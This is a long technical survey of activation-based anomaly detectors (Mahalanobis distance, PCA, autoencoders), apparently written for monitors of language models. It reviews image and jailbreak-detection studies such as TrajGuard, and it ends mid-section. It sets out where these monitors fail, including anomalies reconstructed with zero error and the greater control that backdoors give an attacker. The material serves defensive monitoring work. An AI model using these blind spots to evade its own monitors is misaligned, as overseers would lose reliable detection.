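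Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, made Mahalanobis distance a standard detector for image classifiers. They computed a separate mean for each class and one covariance matrix from every example's offset from its own class mean. The score was M² to the nearest class mean. They shared one covariance because Gaussian classes with different means and the same covariance give class probabilities of the same form as a neural classifier's output layer. They therefore conjectured that the features feeding into that layer would follow such a distribution. Sharing also pools the examples from all classes into a single estimate.

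Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers as anomalies. At a 5% false positive rate, the distance alone detected 54.5% of the house numbers, while ODIN, an earlier method that uses the classifier's confidence, detected 86.6%. They raised the distance's detection rate to 96.4% by changing each input slightly in the direction that reduced its distance, which separated normal and anomalous images better, and by taking a weighted sum of scores from several layers.

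Lee and colleagues chose the weights by logistic regression on validation samples. If those samples include known anomalies, the detector may do poorly on other kinds. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tested this in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, the AUROC on photographs of scenes was 0.982 when they tuned the detector on such photographs, but 0.434, worse than guessing, when they tuned it on house numbers. Lee and colleagues report that tuning without out-of-distribution samples preserved performance, and a builder who can't list the anomalies in advance has to tune that way.

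Ahuja and colleagues objected to the shared covariance. In a network trained to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, the two classes' activations had distributions with visibly different shapes, even at the output. Giving each class its own covariance made little difference near the output of a digit classifier, but on an inner layer it raised the AUROC for adversarially altered images from 0.626 to 0.920. With separate covariances, log det Σ differs between classes, so the builder has to compare the full log density instead of M² alone. Each class also needs enough examples to estimate its own matrix.

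A language-model monitor has no ready-made classes. A builder could treat kinds of work, such as emails and code, as classes, but would then need to label the trusted examples by kind, though not by safety.

### Which directions carry the signal

Kamoi and Kobayashi asked why Lee and colleagues' distance works so well when its assumption about the features is implausible. They split the 512 directions of a CIFAR-10 network's final features into the nine with the most variance and the other 503. The top nine accounted for about 70% of the variance and contained nearly all the information about the classes. A simple classifier using only those nine was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512, while one using only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate.

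The pattern was reversed for detecting house numbers. M² computed over the 503 lower-variance directions had an AUROC of 0.941, slightly above the 0.939 for all 512, while the top nine reached only 0.881. The detector's success therefore came mostly from directions that the classifier used little, along which anomalous images vary much more than normal ones.

If class information contributes so little, a single mean should do as well as ten. In this test it did, with an AUROC of 0.939 for both. This is encouraging for language-model monitors, which usually have only one mean. But on one adversarial attack against a CIFAR-100 network, class means gave 0.853 and a single mean gave 0.735.

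Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found nearly the opposite with anomalies that resemble the normal data. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, so both sets were ordinary photographs of objects and animals. The 120 highest-variance directions separated the two sets, and the rest added to the score without helping to separate them. The full distance had an AUROC of 0.750, and keeping only the top 76 directions raised it to 0.797. Using a single mean gave 0.529, barely better than chance.

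The two results are compatible. House numbers look nothing like the training photographs, and they shift activations along directions in which normal images vary little. An unfamiliar kind of animal has the same visual features as a familiar one in a different combination, so its activations differ along the high-variance directions. No choice of directions is therefore safe against every anomaly. The choice depends on whether the builder expects subtle variations on normal inputs, which favor keeping only the top components, or inputs that look foreign, which favor relying on the low-variance directions.

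### Subtracting a background score

Ren and colleagues' fix for dilution is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts a background score, which is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the trusted data without regard to class:

relative score for class k = M² to class k − M² to the background.

The final score is the lowest of these across all classes. The two Gaussians are the same along directions unrelated to class, so the contributions from those directions cancel.

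Ren and colleagues simulated a case in which the relative score works much better than M², using points with 1,024 coordinates. In the first coordinate, the two normal classes were centred on −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the anomalies on −3 and +3. The other 1,023 coordinates were noise. An anomaly is eight standard deviations from the nearest class, which adds 64 to M², but the noise gives M² a standard deviation of about 45. M² had an AUROC of 0.831. The relative score removes nearly all of this noise. It averages about 0 for normal points and about 56 for anomalies, and its AUROC was 1.

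Real data gave smaller gains, and sometimes none:

| Test | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 as anomalies | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| DNA from unfamiliar bacteria | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Requests of an unfamiliar kind, language model BERT before fine-tuning | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| The same requests, BERT after fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.976 |

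Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning BERT to classify the requests removed most of the irrelevant variation, leaving little for the background score to cancel. They also found that the ordinary distance could become a worse detector as the model improved. On the DNA task, its AUROC peaked at 0.662 early in training and then fell to 0.531, while the relative version kept improving before levelling off. Anyone who updates the monitored model should therefore retest the detector as well as refit it.

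Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified version of the relative distance on the "quirky" language models in preliminary experiments, but dropped it after it performed poorly compared with the ordinary distance. It probably struggled partly because the method relies on classes. If the trusted set is a single class, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are identical, and Ren and colleagues' score is zero for every input. A language-model version needs some other background, and how well it works depends on whether that background captures the irrelevant variation.

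### Normalising the length

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) uses an even simpler fix. It divides every activation by its length before fitting the detector, and does the same to each new activation before scoring it. The detector then uses only the activation's direction.

Müller and Hein were responding to a mismatch between real features and the Gaussian model. In high dimensions, Gaussian points all have nearly the same length, close to √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²), where tr Σ is the total variance and ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean. They found that feature vectors in many image classifiers varied much more in length, both within and between classes. In one network, SwinV2-B, images with long feature vectors got high anomaly scores and images with short ones got low scores, whether or not they were anomalous. This explains why plain black or single-colour images, which often had short feature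 vectors, passed as normal.

Across 44 image classifiers and five sets of anomalies, normalising the features raised average recall from 57.5% to 65.1% at a 5% false positive rate. Recall improved for 41 of the 44 networks. One network, whose recall rose from 4.5% to 55.5%, accounts for more than a point of the average gain, but improvements of 5 to 15 points were common. Two of the three networks that got worse came from a training recipe that already produced feature lengths close to what the Gaussian model predicts, so normalising had little to correct.

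All of these tests used image classifiers with class means, so the gain may not carry over to a language model's residual stream. Normalising also discards the length of each activation, so a normalised detector can't detect an anomaly that changes only the length. Normalising takes very little effort to try, and checking the lengths first gives some idea of whether it will help.

### How a bad fit shows itself

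A builder can detect most bad fits without any anomalous examples, by comparing M² on the trusted set with M² on held-out normal examples. When S is invertible and the builder uses it without shrinkage, the average M² on the trusted set is exactly d, however poor the estimate. The held-out average is higher, because S underestimates the variance in directions where the trusted examples happened to vary little, and new examples don't share that coincidence. For Gaussian activations, the expected held-out average is d(n + 1)/(n − d − 2). With 4,096 coordinates:

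| Trusted examples | Average M² on the trusted set | Expected average M² on held-out normal examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,096 | 22,710 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 6,941 |
| 50,000 | 4,096 | 4,462 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 4,271 |

Even with 100,000 examples, the gap is about two standard deviations of M². With 10,000, a threshold set on the trusted examples would flag nearly every normal input. Setting the threshold on a calibration set corrects the false positive rate, but noise in the estimate still makes anomalies harder to detect.

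When there are fewer examples than coordinates, some software substitutes a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions with no measured variance. With 2,000 linearly independent trusted examples, each one then has an M² of exactly 1,999, so the scores can't be used to tell which ones are unusual.

If the average held-out score looks right but the standard deviation is much larger than √(2d), the activations probably aren't Gaussian. Müller and Hein used several checks that locate the problem. They sampled points from the fitted Gaussian and compared their lengths with those of real features. They compared the quantiles of real features along individual directions with those of a Gaussian, and found far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. They also plotted feature length against anomaly score to see whether the detector was mostly measuring length.

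For detectors that use class means, one study measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared estimate, averaged over all directions. The departure was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, where the Mahalanobis distance had worked badly, and 0.05 for a network where it had worked well. Normalising reduced the SwinV2-B figure to 0.12.

They also looked at which normal images caused the false alarms. A good fit would spread these evenly over the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the photograph collection the networks were trained on. For SwinV2-B, they came from 634 classes before normalising and 728 after. The same check works for a language model if the builder sorts the held-out examples by kind of request. If most false alarms come from one kind, such as code, a single covariance matrix fits that kind badly.

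## Fitting a PCA detector

A PCA detector starts from the same mean and sample covariance as a Mahalanobis detector, but it needs only the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, not its inverse. It can therefore be fitted with fewer examples than coordinates.

1. Record one activation for each of n trusted examples, and compute the mean μ and the sample covariance S.
2. Find the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of S and their eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. At most n − 1 of the eigenvalues are above zero.
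3. Choose a number k and keep the first k eigenvectors.
4. For a new activation x, compute its coordinates along them, zᵢ = uᵢᵀ(x − μ).
5. Rebuild the activation as μ + z₁u₁ + … + zₖuₖ. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and this copy, which equals ‖x − μ‖² − (z₁² + … + zₖ²).
6. Score the calibration set and choose a threshold.

With 4,096 coordinates and k = 256, each score takes about a million multiplications, compared with 8.4 million for the full Mahalanobis distance. As *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes, the subspace that keeps the most variance is also the one with the smallest reconstruction error. But this subspace is the best only for the examples used to fit it. In the extreme case of 200 trusted examples and k = 199, the detector reconstructs every trusted activation perfectly, while new normal activations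 still have errors above zero. The calibration set therefore matters as much here as for Mahalanobis distance.

### Choosing k

If k, the number of components kept, is 0, the reconstruction error is the squared Euclidean distance from the mean. If k equals the number of coordinates, the error is zero for every input. A common rule for choosing k is to keep the fewest components that account for a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%.

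The same share of variance can require very different values of k in different layers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) reports that 99.5% of the variance took 29 of 512 dimensions near the output of an image classifier, but 463 of 512 at an inner layer. The rule is also based only on how well the detector rebuilds normal activations, and a subspace that rebuilds those well may rebuild anomalies well too. Ndiour and colleagues chose the share for their tests using a separate collection of anomalous images, which isn't possible with only normal data.

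Two later studies of image classifiers report that k matters little over a wide range. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) kept 1,000 components for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for smaller ones. *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) kept 256 of 2,048, and its method still worked well with only 70% of the original signal. But both studies varied k in a score that combined PCA with the classifier's outputs, which may have hidden some of the effect. Someone using PCA by itself should try several values and compare the errors on trusted and held-out normal examples. A large gap means that k is too high for the number of examples.

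### Three scores that go by the name PCA

Besides the reconstruction error, researchers use the name PCA for two other scores. One is Hotelling's T², the distance from the mean inside the subspace:

T² = z₁²/λ₁ + … + zₖ²/λₖ.

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance after projecting onto the top k components, as in the projected detector described earlier. The other score uses the angle between the activation and the leading component:

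θ = arccos(x · u₁ / ‖x‖).

The angle doesn't depend on the activation's length. The version described below also doesn't subtract the mean, so it measures the angle from the origin rather than from the centre of the trusted activations.

The three scores can give completely different results for the same activation, so a report that "PCA" worked or failed means little unless it specifies the score.

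### What PCA shares with Mahalanobis distance

The reconstruction error, which engineers call Q, uses nothing that a full Mahalanobis distance doesn't already use. The covariance matrix is the sum of λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ over all its eigenvectors, so its inverse is the sum of uᵢuᵢᵀ/λᵢ. Substituting that into the formula for M² gives

M² = Σ zᵢ²/λᵢ = T² + Σ zᵢ²/λᵢ over i > k.

The reconstruction error is made up of the coordinates that T² leaves out:

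Q = Σ zᵢ² over i > k.

Q and the second part of M² therefore use the same coordinates, but M² divides each squared coordinate by its normal variance and Q doesn't. If the variances outside the top k all equal σ², then M² = T² + Q/σ², so Q and the second part of M² rank activations identically.

Suppose there are three directions with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01, and the detector keeps only the first. A shift of three standard deviations adds 9 to M² in any direction, but its effect on Q varies enormously:

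| Shift from the mean | T² | Q | M² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 along the direction with variance 100 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 along the direction with variance 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.3 along the direction with variance 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 9 |

Normal activations have an average Q of 1.01 here, so the last shift would be invisible to a detector that used Q.

### When each weighting wins

Whether Q or M² is better at detecting an anomaly outside the top k directions depends on the variance along the anomaly's direction. A shift of size s along a direction with variance λ adds s² to Q and s²/λ to the second part of M². For Gaussian activations, the standard deviation of Q is √(2Σλᵢ²) and that of the second part of M² is √(2m), where the sum runs over the m directions outside the top k. Relative to these standard deviations, the shift raises Q more than the second part of M² if λ is above the root mean square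 of the variances outside the top k, and less if λ is below it.

For example, take 4,096 coordinates with k = 256. Of the remaining 3,840 directions, let 100 have a variance of 1 and the rest a variance of 0.01. At a 1% false positive rate, the recall would be:

| Shift | Recall using Q | Recall using the second part of M² |
|---|---|---|
| 8 along a direction with variance 1 | 91% | 6% |
| 2 along a direction with variance 0.01 | 2% | 98% |

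M² misses the larger shift because it gives each of the 3,740 low-variance directions as much weight as each of the 100 higher-variance ones, which dilutes the shift. Q nearly ignores the low-variance directions, which helps it detect the larger shift but makes it miss the smaller one.

Q also copes better with a small trusted set, because it never divides by the underestimated small eigenvalues.

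Q cannot detect deviations that lie within the subspace of the top k components. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that an activation can be arbitrarily far from every normal example and still have zero reconstruction error. They take the reconstruction of a normal example at the edge of the data and move it outwards within the subspace. PCA reconstructs every point along the way perfectly, but T² grows with the square of the distance and would soon exceed its threshold.

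In the image experiments described earlier, Q and M² are therefore better suited to the low-variance shifts from house numbers, and T² to the high-variance shifts from unfamiliar animals and objects. A builder who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect can compute both T² and Q from a single fit.

### How factories came to run T² and Q together

PCA goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933, according to SAS's software manual *The MVPMODEL Procedure*. Factories originally charted one measurement at a time and raised an alarm when it left its usual range. MacGregor and Kourti (1995) describe how factories moved to charts of Hotelling's T², which track several measurements at once, and then to PCA methods for plants whose computers recorded large numbers of variables.

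Jackson and Mudholkar (1979) proposed tests for whether the residuals left after keeping only k components, for a single observation or a group, are larger than normal variation would produce. They assumed that the covariance matrix is known, which they considered reasonable for many quality-control applications. This assumption is much less reasonable for a language-model monitor with thousands of coordinates and a few thousand examples.

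T² and Q respond to different faults. Suppose a reactor's temperature and pressure normally rise together. If an operator runs the reactor far above its usual rate, both readings are extreme but keep their usual relationship, so T² is high and Q is low. If the temperature sensor sticks while the pressure changes, that relationship no longer holds and Q rises, even though each reading is within its normal range. Wang and Jiang point out in *Fault Reconstruction Approach in Principal Component Subspace* that some process and sensor faults are consistent with the PCA model, and that only T² can detect those.

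Yue and Qin (2001), in *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index*, merged the two statistics into one:

φ = Q/δ² + T²/τ².

Here δ² and τ² are the control limits for Q and T², values that normal observations rarely exceed. Dividing by them puts the two statistics on a common scale. The sum of the scaled statistics has the same form as M² when the variances outside the top k components are equal, but the control limits set its relative weights.

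The combined index φ has its own limit. If that limit is set at the same false positive rate as the two separate limits, it can't be below 1, because φ exceeds 1 whenever either statistic exceeds its limit. An observation at 90% of both limits has a φ of 1.8 and may trigger an alarm, even though neither statistic would trigger one separately. But an observation that slightly exceeds one limit can pass without an alarm if the other statistic is near zero.

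After an alarm, engineers often check which variables contributed most to the score, since those are most likely to be faulty. This is harder with activations because their coordinates don't correspond to labelled sensors.

### PCA on image classifiers

Ndiour and colleagues applied the same two scores to neural networks. They fitted a probability distribution inside the subspace, which corresponds to T², and computed the reconstruction error separately. They called the two scores "complementary by design" but left combining them to future work. They also tried kernel PCA, which applies PCA after a nonlinear transformation, so it can follow a curved surface. The table gives AUROCs for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the anomalies.

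| Layer | Mahalanobis distance | Density inside the subspace | Reconstruction error | Reconstruction error, kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the output | 0.952 | 0.950 | 0.967 | 0.939 |
| Further in | 0.864 | 0.888 | 0.485 | 0.924 |
| Furthest in | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.772 | 0.985 |

The reconstruction error was the best linear score near the output but slightly worse than guessing one layer further in. Ndiour and colleagues attribute the failures to the more complicated, nonlinear structure of inner layers, and the kernel results support this explanation. Another possible cause is that capturing 99.5% of the variance at the worst layer takes 239 of its 256 dimensions, which leaves only 17 in which an anomaly could show up. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, however, the reconstruction error beat Mahalanobis distance at all four layers.

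A later paper by Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-Of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection* (2022), used linear reconstruction error alone to find defects in photographs of manufactured objects. The method averaged an AUROC of 0.984, close to PatchCore's 0.991, and needed only one layer of a pretrained network and no stored patches.

Wang and colleagues compared the reconstruction error with Mahalanobis distance on larger networks trained on ImageNet. They then combined the error with the classifier's logits, the raw class scores from which it computes probabilities. Their score, ViM, ranks images by

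α√Q − log Σ exp(lⱼ),

where lⱼ is the logit for class j and α scales the residual to match the typical size of the largest logit. (They measure the residual from a point calculated from the classifier's weights rather than from the mean.) The results below are for one network, BiT. The second column is the average length of the residual, √Q.

| Anomalies | Average residual | AUROC, residual alone | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, ViM |
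|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 8.16 | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.989 |
| Images selected to fool classifiers | 5.16 | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.839 |
| Varied everyday photographs | 5.04 | 0.806 | 0.831 | 0.915 |
| Plants and animals | 4.65 | 0.768 | 0.857 | 0.893 |

The residual works well for textures, which have little in common with photographs of whole objects. It gets steadily worse as the anomalies fit the subspace better, and plants and animals from unfamiliar species fit it best. Mahalanobis distance does better on those, probably because it also measures distance inside the subspace and has a separate mean for each class. Averaged over the four sets, Mahalanobis distance beat the residual on five of the six networks that Wang and colleagues tested, but never by more than about 0.03. ViM beat both on all six, but its advantage comes partly from logits for known classes, which a detector fitted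 on a language model's residual stream doesn't have.

Guan and colleagues looked into why the reconstruction error can fail. Its square root is

√Q = ‖x − μ‖ sin θ,

where θ is now the angle between the centred activation and its projection onto the subspace. In a ResNet-50 classifier, anomalous images had larger angles, as one would hope. But normal images lay further from the mean, and their greater distance offset their smaller angles, so the errors of the two groups overlapped heavily.

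Guan and colleagues divide √Q by the length of the whole activation, ‖x‖, a fix similar to Müller and Hein's for Mahalanobis distance. The corrected error, r, still separated the groups only weakly, so they multiplied an existing score based on the logits by 1 − r. This raised the average AUROC from 0.862 to 0.888 for one such score and from 0.930 to 0.958 for a stronger one. These gains suggest that PCA captures information the logits lack, but they are poor evidence for using PCA alone. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes PCA's failure to the flat subspace rather than the activations' lengths, and returns to kernel PCA.

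### PCA on language models

Two detectors from 2026 apply PCA to language models, and neither uses the reconstruction error.

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) introduces LatentBiopsy, which measures the angle between the activation at a prompt's last token and the first principal component of activations from 200 safe prompts. It fits a Gaussian to the safe prompts' angles and gives a high score to any angle far from their mean in either direction. Across six versions of two small Qwen models, including some altered to stop them refusing requests, the AUROC for separating harmful prompts from ordinary instructions ranged from 0.937 to 0.964. Adding more components lowered it by 0.033 to 0.063.

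These results are less useful for a working monitor than they look. The reported precision implies that catching 90% of the harmful prompts would have meant flagging between 7% and 13% of the ordinary ones. The harmful prompts also had nearly identical angles, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for ordinary prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks the most likely explanation is that they all come from AdvBench, whose prompts share a narrow template. If so, the detector may be responding to the template rather than to harm. LatentBiopsy's perfect separation of the AdvBench prompts from harmless prompts with aggressive wording would then also be less impressive, because the harmless prompts came from a different collection.

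Llorente-Saguer chose the layer using the harmful test prompts, but this probably matters less, since the AUROC varied by under 0.08 across layers. A simpler score, based on the angle to the mean activation, did slightly better than LatentBiopsy on two of the six models, so it is a sensible baseline.

The paper also reports that the two model families place harmful prompts on opposite sides of ordinary ones, but this difference may be an accident of the calculation. In Qwen3.5, harmful prompts had an average angle of about 1.80 radians and ordinary ones about 1.17. In the base version of Qwen2.5, the averages were 1.36 and 1.82. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and reversing it turns every angle θ into π − θ. That would change the Qwen3.5 averages to 1.34 and 1.97, similar to those in Qwen2.5. The reversal doesn't affect the anomaly score, which treats both sides alike.

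*TrajGuard*, the jailbreak detector that scores each token of the response, uses distance inside the subspace. At each of its eight layers, it averages the activations of the last three tokens and projects the average onto 64 principal components. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance to a Gaussian fitted to 8,000 harmless instructions and subtracts the distance to another fitted to 10,000 malicious ones. The first distance is the square root of a T² score. The second requires labelled malicious instructions, so TrajGuard is not purely an anomaly detector, and we can't infer from its results how well T² would work alone.

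TrajGuard smooths this difference over recent tokens and averages it across layers. If the result stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, the system pauses the response and has a language model judge whether it is safe. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, this reduced the average success rate of 12 kinds of jailbreak from 75% to 5%.

Much of the system's precision comes from the judge. The threshold was the 99.5th percentile of scores on harmless validation examples, chosen to keep the false positive rate to at most 0.5%. The rate on the harmless test prompts was 18.4% without the judge, but adding the judge brought the increase over the undefended model down to only 1.0%. Many of those test prompts were safe questions chosen because they sound dangerous, so they were probably harder than the validation examples. The judge also accounts for most of the added time, which was about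 190 milliseconds per response for the full system, compared with 0.8 for the PCA scores alone.

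## Fitting an autoencoder detector

An autoencoder detector replaces PCA's flat subspace with a surface that a neural network learns from the trusted set. The first half of the network, the encoder E, turns an activation x into a shorter vector z = E(x). The second half, the decoder D, turns z back into a full-length activation. The layer that holds z is the bottleneck, and the possible values of z make up the latent space. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error,

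‖x − D(E(x))‖².

1. Record an activation for each trusted example, subtract the mean, and set some examples aside for validation.
2. Choose the width of the bottleneck and the layers on either side of it.
3. Starting from random weights, use gradient descent to reduce the training loss, which is the average reconstruction error on the remaining trusted examples.
4. Stop when the error on the validation examples no longer falls.
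5. Score the calibration set, which must not overlap with the validation examples, and choose a threshold.

For activations with 4,096 coordinates, an autoencoder with hidden layers of 1,024, 256 and 1,024 units has about 8.9 million weights, so each score takes about as much compute as a full Mahalanobis distance. The fitted autoencoder depends on the starting weights and on when training stops, so two people using the same trusted set will get different autoencoders, even though they would compute the same covariance matrix.

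Like PCA's reconstruction error, the score barely changes when an activation shifts slightly along a low-variance direction. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before training helps if the direction lies along a single coordinate, but not if it combines many. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, warns against treating the score as a calibrated probability, since an expressive autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs with low error.

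### A linear autoencoder is PCA

If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the autoencoder is just a slow way to do PCA. With a bottleneck of width k, the reconstruction of a centred activation x is BAx, where the matrix A compresses x to k numbers and B expands them again. Every reconstruction therefore lies in the k-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of B. The best reconstruction within any subspace is the nearest point, and the subspace with the smallest average squared distance to the data is the one PCA finds. At the optimum,

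BA = UUᵀ,

where the columns of U are the first k principal components. The numbers in the bottleneck can still differ from the PCA coordinates, because A = C⁻¹Uᵀ and B = UC give the same product for any invertible matrix C. The reconstruction errors are identical to PCA's.

Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that this is the only minimum of the training loss, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a worse minimum. Gradient descent can still be slow. Baldi pointed out elsewhere that the loss has many saddle points, where the slope is zero but some directions still lead down, and that the saddle points with the lowest loss are the hardest to escape.

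Any advantage an autoencoder has over PCA must come from nonlinear structure in the activations. Suppose trusted activations have two coordinates and lie on the curve x₂ = x₁², with x₁ spread evenly between −1 and 1. An autoencoder with a bottleneck of one number can store x₁ and rebuild the point as (x₁, x₁²).

| Point | PCA reconstruction error, k = 1 | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder reconstruction error |
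|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), on the curve | 0.44 | 8 | 0 |
| (0, 1), off the curve | 0.44 | 5 | 1 |

PCA can't tell the two points apart, and Mahalanobis distance ranks the normal one as more anomalous. Only the autoencoder gets them right.

One can check whether real activations curve enough to matter by fitting PCA with the same k and comparing its error with the autoencoder's on held-out normal examples. If the autoencoder's error is no lower, either the activations are close to flat or the training has gone wrong, and PCA is the better choice. A lower error shows that the autoencoder has found some curvature, but doesn't show that it will detect anomalies better.

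### Width, depth and when to stop

*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018) tested ten bottleneck widths on MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits. Each network was trained on one digit, with the other nine as anomalies. With 0 as the normal digit, the AUROC was 0.948 at width 2, peaked at 0.989 at width 8, and varied between about 0.85 and 0.95 at widths of 128 and above. With 2 as the normal digit, the AUROC peaked at 0.900 at width 4 and fell to 0.652 at width 798, roughly the number of pixels in the image.

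An autoencoder with a wide bottleneck can copy anomalies too, because it has room for details that normal examples never use. If the bottleneck is narrow, some normal examples get high errors because the network can't store everything that distinguishes them from each other. This problem is worse when the trusted set contains several kinds of example. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues trained networks on the digits 4, 5 and 7 together, and widening the bottleneck from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893 (*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, 2026). They argue that a narrow bottleneck tends to keep what the kinds have in common and drop what is specific to each.

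Training loss can't show which bottleneck width is best, because it usually keeps falling as the bottleneck widens. *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025) tested ordinary autoencoders with widths of 4, 8 and 12. The wider ones had lower losses, but they generally detected anomalies less well and varied more between training runs.

*Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (Yong and Brintrup, 2022) disputes the need for one. Yong and Brintrup trained autoencoders on CIFAR photographs and used house numbers as anomalies. Making the middle layer at least as wide as the input barely changed the AUROC (0.692, compared with 0.686). Adding skip connections, which carry data around the bottleneck, raised it to 0.816. These networks could in principle have copied every input, but Yong and Brintrup suggest that nonlinearity and the ordinary side effects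 of training were enough to prevent it. When clothing images were normal and digits were anomalous, however, skip connections lowered the AUROC from 0.986 to 0.912. Narrowing a wide network therefore won't always make it a better detector.

A builder can check whether the bottleneck is too narrow or too wide using only normal data. If it is too narrow, some kinds of held-out example will have much higher reconstruction errors than others. To check whether it is too wide, the builder can take each coordinate from a different trusted activation, which keeps every value ordinary but destroys the correlations between coordinates. A network that reconstructs these scrambled activations well is copying its input. A network that reconstructs them poorly may still miss real anomalies, which are usually much less scrambled.

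Errors also depend on how complicated an input is. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that more complex inputs tend to get higher scores whether or not the training data contained inputs like them. Denouden and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The AUROC was 0.999 when the normal digit was 1, which is simpler than almost anything else, and only 0.778 when it was 8. A monitor on a language model could have the same bias, flagging complicated but harmless prompts and missing simple but strange ones.

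Adding layers lets the surface bend more sharply. For the curve x₂ = x₁², Bouman and Heskes tried a network with a layer of five units on either side of a one-number bottleneck, then a deeper one with layers of 100 and 20 units to model the curve better. Both networks reconstructed points well beyond the ends of the data, so extra depth doesn't stop an autoencoder from copying anomalies. It also adds weights to fit, so it is more sensible to start with a small network.

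If training stops too early, the autoencoder reconstructs normal examples badly, and if it stops too late, the network can memorise the trusted set. Denouden and colleagues trained for at most 500 epochs and stopped after 20 epochs without improvement on held-out normal images. This rule protects against both problems, but it doesn't measure how well the network reconstructs anomalies. Bouman and Heskes found that regions where anomalies are reconstructed well could disappear after one epoch and return after the next. Two checkpoints with nearly the same validation error may therefore miss different anomalies.

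### Anomalies rebuilt with zero error

*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) explains that autoencoders rebuild anomalies because the training loss measures errors only on normal examples, so nothing keeps the error high elsewhere. Bouman and Heskes show that their proof for PCA, described earlier, also applies to linear autoencoders. At the optimum, both compute UUᵀx, which leaves every point in the subspace unchanged, however far it is from the data. They also extend the proof to networks with bias terms, which add a constant to each layer's output.

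For nonlinear networks, they prove this only in a simple case, where the normal points lie on a diagonal line and the network uses a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Every normal point gives the unit a positive input. So does any point much further out along the same diagonal, and the network reconstructs it perfectly.

They argue informally that larger ReLU networks can fail in the same way as a linear autoencoder, because there is often a region beyond the edge of the data where no further units switch on or off and the network is therefore linear. In their experiments with two-dimensional data, a network trained on a single cluster had lower errors in a region far outside that cluster than in much of the cluster. A network trained on two clusters accurately reconstructed some points in the gap between them.

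Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, mostly avoided the problem far from the data. But with two clusters, a strip between them still had lower error than many normal points. Sigmoid units also make deep networks harder to train.

Bouman and Heskes then trained an image autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a bottleneck of two numbers. They picked a point in the latent space away from the normal examples and decoded it into an image. The image shared some features with the three digits but resembled none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal training image was 8.47, so any threshold that flagged it would also flag every normal training image. A network trained on 0 and 1 reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for normal images.

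These failures appeared in only some networks, depending on the digits and the random starting weights. A builder with only normal data can't tell whether a particular network will fail on future inputs. Some well-reconstructed regions were harmless. One decoded to a slanted 1, an unusual but legitimate digit.

Bouman and Heskes searched for these regions deliberately, so their results don't show how often real anomalies land in them. Denouden and colleagues found natural examples, in which a network trained on zeros reconstructed some other digits better than it did at least 48% of the test zeros. An attacker who writes prompts has less control over a language model's activations than someone who can set every pixel of an image, and so may find the worst constructed cases hard to reproduce. An attacker who trains a backdoor into the model has more control.

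Bouman and Heskes recommend searching a trained autoencoder for such anomalies before relying on it. A grid search works for a two-dimensional latent space. For a larger one, they suggest treating the search as an optimisation problem. A builder could start from latent points far from those of the trusted examples, decode them, and adjust them by gradient descent to reduce the reconstruction error. If the search finds points with low errors far from all trusted activations, the detector needs a second score.

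### Adding a distance in the latent space

Denouden and colleagues had already proposed such a score in 2018. If an anomaly lies on the learned surface but far from the normal examples, its reconstruction error is low but its position in the latent space is unusual. They therefore add a Mahalanobis distance measured there:

score = M(E(x)) / σ_M + ℓ(x) / σ_ℓ.

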